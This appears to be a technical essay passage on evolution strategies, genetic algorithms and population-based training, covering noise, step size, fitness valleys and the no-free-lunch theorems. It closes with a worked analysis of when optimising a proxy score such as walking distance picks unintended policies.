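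The term after the minus sign is the score lost to the update's random sideways movement on a curved landscape. More copies make that movement shorter, so the loss is inversely proportional to N.

The best σ is the one that minimises σ² tr[Q²]/2 + s²/σ², which gives

σ* = (2s²/tr[Q²])^(1/4)

Suppose s = 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and tr[Q²] = 2 × 10⁸. Then 2s²/tr[Q²] is 10⁻¹², and its fourth root, σ*, is 0.001. These values were chosen to give the σ that Dailey and colleagues used, so the match is not evidence for the model. The fourth root reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so four times as much noise only doubles σ*.

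The example can show the effect of N as well. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in each of 200 directions and zero in the rest, which gives the same tr[Q²]. Let ‖g‖ be 10 and α be 0.0005. Each update then gains or loses the following, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Copies | Progress | Penalty | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.289 | 0.500 | −0.211 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.250 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 0.289 | 0.083 | 0.205 |
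| 100 | 0.289 | 0.025 | 0.264 |
| 1,000 | 0.289 | 0.003 | 0.286 |

Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 30 turns a loss into a steady gain, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 makes almost no difference. With 30 copies, making σ ten times too small or too large would cut the progress to 0.050 points, which is less than the penalty, so the model would get worse on average.

Dailey and colleagues found this plateau in practice. They took saved copies of a language model from a training run on Sudoku and made 30 independent updates at each population size N. The average gain rose with N and levelled off at about N = 30, while the updates kept getting shorter. They also varied σ and found that small and large values did worse than intermediate ones after 300 updates.

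The plateau occurs only if α stays the same. With more copies the engineer can use a larger α, and in the model the gain at the best α grows in proportion to N until the steps overshoot along the slope itself. A large population also helps late in training. As the slope flattens, progress shrinks but the penalty doesn't, so a search with few copies stalls sooner.

The noise s is partly ruggedness on a scale too fine for ES to follow. The language model always gave its most probable answer, so repeating a test would have given the same score. But when Dailey and colleagues moved the weights along a line, accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than σ, and they treat these jumps as noise. Testing each copy on more puzzles averages much of this noise away.

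### Fixed or adaptive sigma

The best σ changes during training as noise and curvature change, and many evolution strategies adjust it. *Challenges in High-dimensional Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Müller and Glasmachers, 2018) examined when this is worth doing. In theory, a search that adapts σ can keep halving its distance to the optimum at a steady rate, while a search with fixed σ approaches an exact optimum as slowly as random guessing.

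Halving the step size σ takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of weights. On a simple bowl-shaped function with 20,000 weights, a million evaluations were still enough to shrink σ about a thousandfold. Müller and Glasmachers extrapolate from this to argue that a search over far more weights would end before adapting σ helped. Learning the full shape of the noise, as CMA-ES does, takes a number of evaluations proportional to the square of the number of weights, and a million were too few even for 2,000 weights. They conclude that these requirements partly justify using very simple methods for networks with millions of weights.

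Noise also limits how small σ can usefully become. Near an optimum, shrinking σ makes the copies' true scores more alike, and if the measurement noise stays the same, progress stalls some distance from the optimum. Running each copy more times helps, and Müller and Glasmachers tested a method that adds runs only when the scores look unreliable. On a simulated two-legged walker, it made training steadier and improved the final score, although the plain version was faster at first. They suggest that the extra runs matter most early in training, because a half-trained walker falls over almost at random, while one with a stable gait scores consistently.

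### When every copy is worse than its parent

In the illustrative example with σ = 0.001, the average copy scores 10 percentage points below its parent, and the copies' scores have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. All 30 copies will therefore almost certainly score worse than the parent, yet the update is expected to improve the parent's score by about 0.2 points.

Dailey and colleagues call this the ES paradox. For Sudoku, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 updates, with 30 copies per update, and scored every copy on the same 800 puzzles. Some copies beat the parent early on, but that share fell to zero partway through training.

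With a smaller σ, some copies again beat the parent, but the model learned much less at σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025 than at 0.001. Dailey and colleagues found that directions that did relatively well far from the parent also tended to do relatively well close to it, so the copies at σ = 0.001 are useful for comparing directions even though they perform poorly.

Another experiment tested whether averaging is necessary. Instead of the usual update, the parent moved along the noise of the best of the 30 copies, shortened to the length of a normal ES step. The parent still improved, but clearly less than with the average. The model may explain why: the best of 30 random draws lies about two standard deviations out, so a step toward it has roughly 0.37 times as much useful movement as an averaged step of the same length.

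The paradox also occurred with another language model on Countdown, and in a network of 60,000 weights trained from scratch on handwritten digits, so it doesn't depend on pretraining or on billions of weights. The explanation is less certain than the observation, because Dailey and colleagues didn't measure tr[Q²], and real landscapes curve in more complicated ways than the modelled landscape does.

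### Crossing a valley

A search that accepts only improvements would reject all 30 of those copies and stay where it was. The same rule makes valleys hard to cross. The difficulty depends on a valley's length, not its depth, because the search rejects every point inside the valley and must cross it in a single mutation. For example, suppose a string has 20 binary components, and each mutation flips each component independently with a probability of 1 in 20. If a better string is two particular flips away and everything between is worse, about 1 mutation in 1,000 reaches it. If it is four flips away, the chance is about 1 in 364,000.

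A search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate can cross a fitness valley in small steps, and the valley's depth matters most. If the search accepts a loss of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T sets its tolerance for losses, its chance of reaching the bottom is about 1 in 20 per attempt for a valley 3T deep and about 1 in 22,000 for one 10T deep. Descending in five small steps instead of one large step doesn't change these figures, because the five probabilities multiply to the same number. A longer valley gives the search more chances to turn back, but this usually adds far less time than extra depth does. Accepting losses is therefore better suited to long, shallow valleys than to short, deep ones, which are easier to jump across in one large step.

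ES can move its centre into a region of low fitness if enough of its copies already land in a better region beyond it, as happened at the strip of zeros.

Nisioti and colleagues compared ES with a GA on an artificial landscape where two tasks alternate every 100 generations. Each task has its own three peaks, and both share a fourth that is slightly higher. A regular ripple adds a grid of local optima separated by valleys. A run succeeds if the average of its population ends at the shared peak.

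With two weights and σ = 0.2, the GA reached the shared peak at every ripple depth because it keeps any mutation that lands on a higher optimum, however rare. ES got stuck once the valleys were deep enough. On the deepest ripple, ES succeeded reliably only at σ = 0.4. With a smaller σ, it couldn't get past the valleys. At σ = 0.8, it found the shared peak but ended there in only 4 of 24 runs, because such wide smoothing merged that peak with those of the current task.

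### Averaging and selection in many dimensions

The GA lost this advantage when the ripple affected more weights. Nisioti and colleagues fixed the number of weights at 128 and varied how many of them the ripple covered. The peaks depended only on two, and any weights outside the ripple had no effect on the score. Both searches used σ = 0.4, the best of three values for each. The table shows how many of 24 runs succeeded:

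| Search | Ripple depth | 2 rippled weights | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ES | 0.8 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| ES | 1.6 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GA | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GA | 0.8 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GA | 1.6 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two of the 128 weights are rippled, both searches always succeed. Success here depends on how many weights affect the score rather than on the total number, which is consistent with the flat directions in language models.

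The GA fails because it depends on at least one child being good. Every mutation changes all the weights, so a child loses a little fitness on each rippled weight. If a change had an even chance of being harmless on any one weight, a quarter of the children would be unharmed with two rippled weights, but only about one in four billion with 32. Larger GA populations helped little. ES can work without a good child because the ripple lowers the fitness of all the copies by similar amounts, so their ranking still indicates the direction of the shared peak. This is the same mechanism as in the ES paradox.

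However, the ripple is unusually regular, and real policies may not have such a landscape. Nisioti and colleagues mutated policies that their GA had found on real control tasks. The children did clearly worse than copies of the parent only on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The ripple result also applies to a GA whose mutations change every weight. If the GA changed only a few weights at a time, each child would lose less fitness.

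Selection also affects whether a search stays in a region it has found. On a smooth landscape with a flat region that suited both tasks, ES reached the region and stayed there. The GA also reached it but drifted away, because every candidate in the region scored the same. The GA ended in the region in 1 of 24 runs with σ = 0.05 and in 21 with σ = 0.01.

### How wide the solutions are

Nisioti and colleagues then measured the region around each solution on real tasks. They moved the weights of every layer in a random direction, by a set fraction of that layer's overall size, and found the distance at which half of the altered policies no longer solved the task. Scaling the noise in this way avoids rewarding a method merely for producing large weights. This table compares the distances with those for PPO, a gradient-based method:

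| Task | ES | GA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 34 times as wide | 15 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Finding a goal in a room | 5.6 | 2.3 |

ES was wider than PPO on all four tasks, which supports the humanoid result with a fairer measure. The GA was an exception on the hill, where Nisioti and colleagues used a version that can reduce its own mutations. In the second half of every run, the mutations were at their minimum of 0.00001, so policies were no longer selected for surviving larger changes. The GA's narrow humanoid policies also came from small mutations, so the size of the noise may matter as much as the choice between averaging and selection.

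The advantage of ES is less clear in the largest networks tested, which had more than a million weights and solved physics puzzles from images. Adding noise of 0.02 to every weight made 6% of altered ES policies lose a level they had solved, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the GA. The ES policies had much larger weights than PPO's, so the same noise was relatively smaller for them, yet they lost levels about as often.

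A search that favors wide regions can also end with a lower score. On HalfCheetah, gradient-based methods scored higher than ES or the GA, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that running well in this task requires finely tuned weights, which sit on narrow peaks that ES smooths out.

### Short-sighted populations

Population-based training is greedy, so it can favour a quick gain over a larger one later. Suppose two robots each walk 6 metres and, with a high learning rate, gain 0.5 metres between comparisons. Cutting the learning rate for one robot takes it to 7 metres at once, because its weights stop jumping about, but it then gains only 0.1 metres between comparisons. It is ahead at the next two comparisons and behind from the third. After ten, it would reach 8 metres and the other robot 11. By then, population-based training may already have replaced the robot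 that kept the high learning rate with a copy of the other.

Waiting longer between comparisons would avoid this mistake, but bad settings would also run for longer. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* instead evaluates some members by how fast they are improving. That should help in the example, although the rate of improvement is harder to measure than the score when scores vary from run to run.

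Another possible fix is to keep the population varied. Nisioti and colleagues trained eight PPO networks on a series of changing tasks and regularly replaced the weights of the worst networks with those of the best. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, so the experiment tested only the effect of copying weights. Within a few tasks, the eight networks had become nearly identical.

The population still did better than ordinary PPO in several settings, but mainly because its eight networks shared one training budget, so each made only an eighth of the usual updates. A single PPO network given the same number of updates as each of the eight learned about as well as the population on the pendulum and nearly as well on the hill. Copying did help on HalfCheetah, where the single network had too few updates to learn properly.

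Rewarding variety could keep a population adaptable. Evidence for this comes from a genetic algorithm (GA) tested on a grid where only one sequence of twelve moves earns a reward and each new task changes which actions make those moves. After a change, the ordinary GA found the new sequence in 11% of cases, while a version that also favoured unusual behaviour found it in 57%.

### When the score itself is wrong

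Suppose the engineer wants a robot that walks but scores it on distance, while a colleague building a robot goalkeeper wants the dive. If both use the same simulator, score, settings and random numbers, they will get the same policy. No choice of σ, N or selection rule can therefore be right for both.

Tuning can fix errors in how the search measures or climbs the score. Running each copy more times keeps a lucky fall from scoring as well as a good gait. A larger σ lowers the smoothed score of a policy that depends on an exact flaw in the simulator, but also that of a careful gait that needs exact weights. A larger N makes ES follow the slope of the smoothed score more accurately, even when that slope leads to the dive.

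In the example with two peaks, the engineer could still get a walker by setting σ to 0.1. But she would know to do this only from watching the robots, so she would be using her knowledge of the task to guide the search. She could also put that knowledge into the score, for instance by subtracting points when the robot's body touches the floor.

If an engineer corrects the score partway through training, the type of search affects whether the policy adapts. Nisioti and colleagues tested a comparable change by repeatedly reversing the order of the actions in two control tasks. The genetic algorithm (GA) relearned the task each time. The evolution strategy (ES) learned one order and stayed with it, because after a switch nearly all its copies of the policy scored the same, leaving it no direction to follow. Changing the step size σ didn't help at any value that let ES learn at all. An engineer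 using ES would probably have to restart the search or use a more varied population.

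## What the no-free-lunch theorems say

The best σ, the best population size and the choice between an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) all depend on the landscape. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because all search methods perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. Their performance can still differ on a particular class of problems, such as robot control.

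Several results share the name "no free lunch". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists one theorem for supervised learning and one for optimisation, along with a separate result about corrupted rewards. The optimisation theorem is the one that applies to gradient-free search.

### The 1997 theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the original theorem under these conditions:

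1. The candidates and the possible scores are both finite in number. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, because the computer stores each weight and each score in a fixed number of bits.
2. The search picks each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores.
3. It never tries the same candidate twice.
4. Its performance depends only on the scores it has seen, in order. The best score after 100 evaluations is one such measure.
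5. The average gives equal weight to every function that assigns a score to each candidate.

Then for any two searches a and b, any number of evaluations m, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, yₘ,

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all functions f, and P is the probability that the search sees exactly that sequence. Because every sequence is equally common for both searches, every measure of performance based on the sequence has the same average.

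The theorem also covers searches that make random choices, such as ES and GAs. Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for scores that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change. They point out that even when the goal is a high score, hill climbing does no better on average than hill descending, which always moves to the worst neighbour.

Many real searches evaluate the same candidate more than once, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct candidates. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that searches that revisit candidates violate the theorem's conditions. Repeats usually just waste evaluations. They hardly matter for an ES searching over a million weights, because its noise will almost never produce the same policy twice.

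### A proof on three candidates

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions. One search tries A and then B. Another tries C first, then A if C scored 1 or B if C scored 0. The last two columns show the scores each search sees:

| A | B | C | A, then B | C, then A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
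| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both searches find a 1 in six of the eight functions. They fail on different sets of functions, but each gets every possible pair of scores from exactly two functions. Using the first score to choose the next candidate doesn't help the second search, because whatever that score is, half the functions that fit it give the next candidate a 1 and half give it a 0.

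The same counting works for any finite problem. Pick a sequence of m scores and ask how many functions would produce it. The search's first candidate is fixed, and its score must be y₁. That determines the second candidate, whose score must be y₂, and so on. After m steps the function has m fixed scores, and every other candidate can have any score. With |X| candidates and |Y| possible scores, |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce the sequence. Here that is 2¹, or two. The search's rule for choosing candidates doesn't appear in the formula. (A search that makes random choices is a random mixture of searches with fixed rules, so the result holds for it too.)

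### When the result holds

Few engineers care about every possible function, but a sharper version of the theorem also covers smaller sets. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all searches perform equally on average over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function that assigns the same scores to the candidates in a different order. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, restates this result.

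The robot's eight stride settings show what this involves. The smooth and rugged landscapes had the same eight distances in different orders. There are 40,320 possible orders, and together they form a closed set. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of evaluations needed to find one of n solutions among |X| candidates, when all orders are equally likely, as

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1)

For the strides this is 9/2, so every search needs 4.5 tries on average to find the 9-metre setting.

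Now suppose the engineer knows that the distances rise to a single peak and then fall. Each of the other seven distances can go on either side of the peak, so only 2⁷, or 128, orders qualify. The settings run from 0 to 7. A search that tries the middle two, 3 and then 4, and then continues in whichever direction is uphill needs only 2.32 tries on average over these 128 orders. Its average over all 40,320 orders is still 4.5, so it must average more than 4.5 on the rest, but there are so many of them that this average is only 4.507. The slight increase doesn't affect the engineer if her robot has a single peak.

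Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, calculated how rare closed sets of functions are. If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, which form four groups according to how many 1s they contain. A closed set must include all or none of each group, so only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6%. With eight candidates, the share falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

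This count is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody picks a set of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise that the few closed sets could be the ones that matter, and give a better argument based on neighbours. In the smooth stride landscape, the scores of neighbouring settings never differ by more than 2 metres. Rearranging the scores can put the 2-metre score next to the 9-metre one, a jump of 7 metres. So a set of landscapes cannot be closed under permutation if they all limit jumps between neighbours to less than the full range of scores. The same applies if they all have fewer local optima than the maximum possible.

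Most engineers would expect a robot whose weights change by a billionth to walk much as before, at least most of the time. That belief would break the theorems' condition. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) shows that local search can outperform blind search when neighbours have similar fitness.

Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. In this case, all searches perform equally if and only if functions that are reorderings of each other have the same probability. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if an engineer thinks the smooth stride landscape is even slightly more likely than the rugged one.

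When these conditions don't hold, the only guarantee is that some search is better than another by some measure. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, note that searches can still tie on the measure an engineer cares about, such as the time to find the maximum. Igel and Toussaint describe this limited guarantee as the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

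### Free lunches

There is a free lunch when one search method outperforms another on average over a whole class of problems. Continuous spaces are one possible source. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. The reason is simplest when scores are continuous, because nearby candidates then have nearby scores and most reorderings of those scores would make the function discontinuous.

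Mathematicians disagree about whether the no-free-lunch theorem holds in continuous spaces. Lockett and Miikkulainen (2017) argue that it does in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of No Free Lunch: Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, while Everitt and colleagues note that the answer depends on how one extends the theorem to infinite spaces. The dispute matters little in practice because computers store weights with limited precision, so the finite theorem is the relevant one. Its conditions already fail because similar weights get similar scores.

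Coevolution is a clearer case. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready studied self-play, in which players compete in training games to produce a champion that later faces an opponent outside the designer's control. They judged the champion by its worst result against any opponent. That result can depend on games nobody has played, so condition 4 of the 1997 theorem fails.

Suppose an engineer has two policies, A and B, for a robot goalkeeper, and a striker can shoot left or right. Each policy either saves or misses each shot, so there are 16 possible combinations of outcomes. The engineer has time for two tests and wants a policy that saves both shots.

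- If she tests A on both shots, keeps it if it saves both and otherwise switches to B, she gets a perfect goalkeeper in 7 of the 16 cases.
- If she tests each policy on a left shot and keeps one that saves it, she gets a perfect goalkeeper in only 6.

The first plan is better on average over every possible case, and this requires no assumption about robots. Wolpert and Macready add that the no-free-lunch result still holds in typical biological coevolution, where there is no champion.

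ES can break condition 4 in a similar way, because the central policy it returns may never have been run. With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, a search that tests two and returns the untested third gets a 1 on four of the eight possible functions. A search that returns the better of the two tested candidates gets a 1 on six. If all functions were equally likely, an engineer should therefore never deploy an untested central policy. Yet Dailey and colleagues found language models for which the central policy kept improving while all 30 of its tested copies scored worse. The average over all functions was misleading there because real scores near the central policy are related to one another.

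The last free lunch depends on assuming that **simple functions are more likely**. Everitt and colleagues argue that a uniform average is a poor way to express ignorance, because nearly all functions look random and have no pattern for a search to use. If some unknown computer program generates the scores, they find it more natural to treat the program's code as a series of coin flips. The probability of a function f is then roughly proportional to

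2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. This is the universal distribution, from the theory of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov complexity.

Everitt and colleagues proved that some searches do better than others under this distribution once there are enough candidates. But for any search, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

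The limit comes from functions with a single isolated peak, such as one that gives a score of 1 to one string of 20 binary components and 0 to all the others. A program can describe this function in about 20 bits plus a constant by giving the peak's position, while listing a random set of scores would take about a million bits. There are about a million such functions, and each has a probability of at least some constant divided by a million, so together they keep a fixed share of the probability as the space grows. On these functions, every search must try about half the candidates on average to find the peak.

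The fixed share may be extremely small. For a search whose own description takes 100 bits, one of the bounds involves a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to notice in practice. Everitt and colleagues say the result is mainly of theoretical importance, but it does show that a simple score function is not necessarily easy to search.

### What the theorems are for

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems don't claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world. He treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool for studying what makes a search succeed. His central formula is a weighted sum,

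expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance of the search on f)

where P(f) is the probability that f is the function the engineer faces. P(f) contains everything about the world and nothing about the search, while the other factor contains everything about the search and nothing about the world. A search performs well when it does well on the functions that are likely, which Wolpert describes as being "aligned" with P(f).

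The uphill stride search takes 2.32 tries on average on single-peaked orders and 4.507 on the others. If the engineer gives each group a probability of one half, with the orders inside each group equally likely, she should expect 3.41 tries. Her advantage over blind search comes entirely from the extra probability she gives to single-peaked orders.

Wolpert proved a second theorem that averages over all possible distributions P(f) instead of all functions. Any two searches perform equally well under this average too, so knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't by itself justify any particular search. The engineer has to say what structure the problems have and choose a search that uses it.

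Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher tests several methods on data the methods haven't learned from and keeps the best. Wolpert shows that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst method does equally well on cases not in the data. He argues that cross-validation therefore relies on an assumption about the world that almost everyone shares but nobody has managed to write down.

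Critics sometimes answer the theorems by assuming that simple explanations are more likely. Wolpert replies that a preference for simplicity is itself a choice of P(f), so a gain under it is consistent with the theorems. He is right about the logic, but Everitt and colleagues argue that their prior is more reasonable than the uniform one, and don't really claim to have refuted the theorem.

Two searches with equal average performance can also differ in risk. One may beat the other by a large margin on some functions and never lose by as large a margin on any. Wolpert speculates that such head-to-head differences might eventually explain why methods like cross-validation are sensible, but very little is known about which searches have this advantage.

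### Tuned settings and active information

Tuning a search also builds knowledge into it. On single-peaked stride landscapes, a search that starts in the middle and works outwards, ignoring the scores, takes 2.69 tries on average instead of 4.5. Following the slope reduces this only to 2.32. Most of the gain comes from the choice of starting point, which can easily seem like a minor setting.

The perturbation scale of an ES works the same way. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the best σ depends on the noise in the scores and the curvature of the landscape, so a well-chosen σ contains information about both. The encoding, the mutation rule and the starting weights also suit some landscapes better than others. The engineer usually gets this information from earlier runs, and a fair comparison should count those runs as part of the search.

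In 2009, William Dembski and Robert Marks introduced a measure of how much such knowledge helps, which they called active information:

I = log₂(q/p)

Blind search succeeds with probability p, and the tuned search succeeds with probability q in the same number of evaluations. If p is 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.5, the tuned search is 500,000 times as likely to succeed. The active information is log₂(500,000), or about 19 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success.

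Active information depends heavily on what counts as blind search. Suppose a policy has 20 weights and every solution has all its weights between −1 and 1. If a blind guess draws each weight from this range, its chance of success, p, might be 10⁻⁶. If it draws from −2 to 2, p is 2²⁰ times smaller, and the active information rises by 20 bits although the tuned search hasn't changed. Active information is therefore useful for comparing searches against an agreed baseline, but it doesn't measure a fixed amount of knowledge in a search.

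Dembski and other supporters of intelligent design argue that evolution could find complex organisms only if an intelligent source had supplied the necessary information, a claim that is disputed. Dembski earlier based a similar argument on the no-free-lunch theorems, and Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem* reports that Wolpert dismissed his treatment of them as "written in jello".

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected in 2007 to the uniform prior behind such arguments. If every fitness function were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as harmful as replacing all its DNA at random. Real organisms usually survive a single mutation, so real fitness landscapes are very unlike typical draws from the uniform prior. Ordinary physics and chemistry can make similar organisms similarly fit, and that regularity gives evolution information without a designer.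 The measurements of the DHFR gene support his objection. When Li and Zhang shuffled the gene's measured scores, which is the reordering that the theorem requires, the shuffled landscape had more than ten times as many peaks as the real one.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) similarly argues that theorems about average learning performance require a way of weighting the possible situations, and hold only for some weightings. A uniform prior is one possible choice and needs justification like any other.

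George Montañez proved a related bound in 2017 on how many targets one search can favour. In its simplest form, the argument goes as follows:

1. Fix a search and the score it uses, and pick one of its evaluations at random. This evaluation has some probability of landing on each candidate, and the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Call any set of k candidates a target. Averaged over all targets of this size, the chance of landing in the target is p = k/|X|, the same as for a blind guess.
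3. The share of targets for which this chance is at least q therefore cannot exceed p/q. Otherwise those targets alone would push the average above p.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.5, a search can favour at most two targets in a million this strongly. In terms of active information, it can gain b bits or more on at most a fraction 2^(−b) of targets. (Here p and q are chances per evaluation, not for a whole run.)

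The bound is correct, but it counts every set of k policies as a target, and almost all of these sets contain scattered policies with nothing in common. The set "policies that keep the robot upright" is very unusual, because policies with similar weights often balance similarly well. A search can therefore favour a tiny share of all targets and still favour many of the ones engineers want.

### Choosing a search for real policies

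The theorems give no reason to prefer ES, a GA or a gradient method for training a robot. They also don't imply that the three will perform equally well, because real policy landscapes don't meet the conditions under which all search methods do.

Gradient methods also use information that the theorem leaves out. In the 1997 framework, a search algorithm receives only each candidate's score. Backpropagation also uses the formula for the score, so OpenAI's finding that ES could be up to 1,000 times slower on handwritten digits doesn't contradict the theorem. A policy-gradient method can't differentiate the robot simulator, but it uses the robot's individual actions and the network's derivatives, and ES uses neither. An engineer has good reason to use this extra information if it is accurate, but may want to try ES on chaotic tasks, where the gradient may not exist.

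The theorem also doesn't account for running time, because Wolpert and Macready count evaluations and explicitly exclude measures such as wall-clock time. An engineer with thousands of processors can run all the copies in an ES population at once, so she may prefer ES to a method that needs fewer evaluations but must finish each one before starting the next.

ES and the GA both rely only on scores, so the comparison between them is closer to what the theorem describes. The theorem leads us to expect trade-offs like the one in the ripple experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, where the GA did better with two weights and ES did better when the ripple covered many weights. To use these results, the engineer has to know which of the two landscapes is more like her robot's.

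Wolpert and Macready advise being "very wary" of generalising from a few test problems. This is sound advice for unrelated problems, but two walking robots share the same physics and often have similar bodies, so a σ that worked on one is a sensible first guess for the other. An engineer who reuses σ assumes that the new landscape resembles the old one. She can test this by comparing several searches on a small version of the task and counting the runs she uses for tuning.

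Wolpert and Macready also suggest blind search as a minimum standard. If a fraction r of all candidates is good enough, m random guesses all miss with probability of about (1 − r)^m. An ES run with 30 copies per update and 500 updates uses 15,000 evaluations. The same number of random guesses has about a 95% chance of including a policy in the top 0.02%, so an ES run that does no better than this has gained nothing from its updates.

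Gan and Isola's RandOpt comes close to this test for language models. It guesses randomly around the pretrained weights and mostly matched or beat ES, although its vote among 50 models gave it an extra advantage. Where random guessing does this well, the starting weights probably matter more than the choice between ES, a GA and a gradient method.

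## Whether no-free-lunch results predict proxy-satisfying behaviour

An engineer who reads that no search beats random guessing on average might conclude that search is bound to miss what she wants. Call a policy's true score the number she would give it if she could measure how well it does what she intends. The argument then runs:

1. Averaged over all objectives, no search method is better than any other.
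2. The search has no access to the true scores, so every way of assigning them to policies is equally likely.
3. The search selects policies by their proxy scores.
4. The search will therefore converge to policies that satisfy the proxy but not the intention.

The way the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy groups results shows why the four-step argument is tempting, though the survey doesn't make that argument. It treats the no-free-lunch theorems as a basis for limits on learning from data, and it puts the result about corrupted rewards in the same category. That category also includes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The survey lists Goodhart's law as unproven.

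### Testing the premises

The first premise is true under the theorem's conditions, but it undermines the conclusion because it also applies to the proxy. If every proxy is equally likely, no search is expected to increase distance more than blind sampling would. Anyone who expects an evolution strategy (ES) to do better is no longer averaging over all objectives.

The second premise is mistaken because an ES's lack of access to the engineer's intention does not make all true objectives equally likely. The engineer chose distance as the score because robots that walk well usually cover ground, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore that connection.

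Suppose the premise is true anyway. The search picks a policy from proxy scores alone, and the true scores are independent of them, so the chosen policy is as likely to be good as one drawn at random. That chance equals the share of all policies that are good, whether a half or one in a million, and searching harder for distance does not change it.

The third premise is correct, but it leaves open whether selecting on the proxy helps. Take three policies, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3, and let each have a true score of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The search selects C. There are eight possible assignments of true scores:

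| A | B | C | True score never falls as proxy rises | True score never rises as proxy rises | Scores rank some pair in opposite orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |

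C is good in four of the eight assignments, as are A and B. If the true score never falls as the proxy rises, four assignments remain, and C is good in three of them. If the true score never rises as the proxy rises, four also remain, but C is good in only one. A policy picked at random is good half the time in all three cases. The search has equally little information about the true scores in each case, so the difference in C's chances comes entirely from the assumed link between the two scores.

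### Shuffling both scores together

Suppose we pair each policy's proxy score with its true score, then shuffle the pairs among the policies, with every order equally likely. The proxy keeps its relationship to the true score, but policies with similar weights no longer tend to get similar scores.

1. The search uses only the proxy side of the cards. However it chooses its next policy, the card there is equally likely to be any card it hasn't yet turned over.
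2. After m different policies, it has therefore turned over a random sample of m cards, whichever search method it is.
3. If it returns the policy with the highest proxy score in that sample, the expected true score depends on the cards and on m, but not on the method.

So an ES, a genetic algorithm (GA) and blind guessing would all do equally well here, on both scores, provided each returns the best policy it has tested. Selecting on the proxy can still help or harm a great deal. Suppose ten robots travel 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 15 metres. The first nine walk, with true scores that rise from 1 to 9, and the tenth dives and has a true score of 0. The expected true score after trying m of them is m(10 − m)/(m + 1), which gives:

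| Robots tried | Expected distance of the one kept | Expected true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5 m | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.3 m | 5.3 |
| 4 | 13.8 m | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.4 m | 3.4 |
| 8 | 14.8 m | 1.8 |
| 10 | 15.0 m | 0 |

Selecting weakly for distance improves the true score, but selecting strongly makes it much worse, whichever search method is used. Across the ten robots, distance and true score have a positive correlation of 0.45. However, a strong search picks the policies with the greatest distance, and a single correlation over all the policies can hide how those few score.

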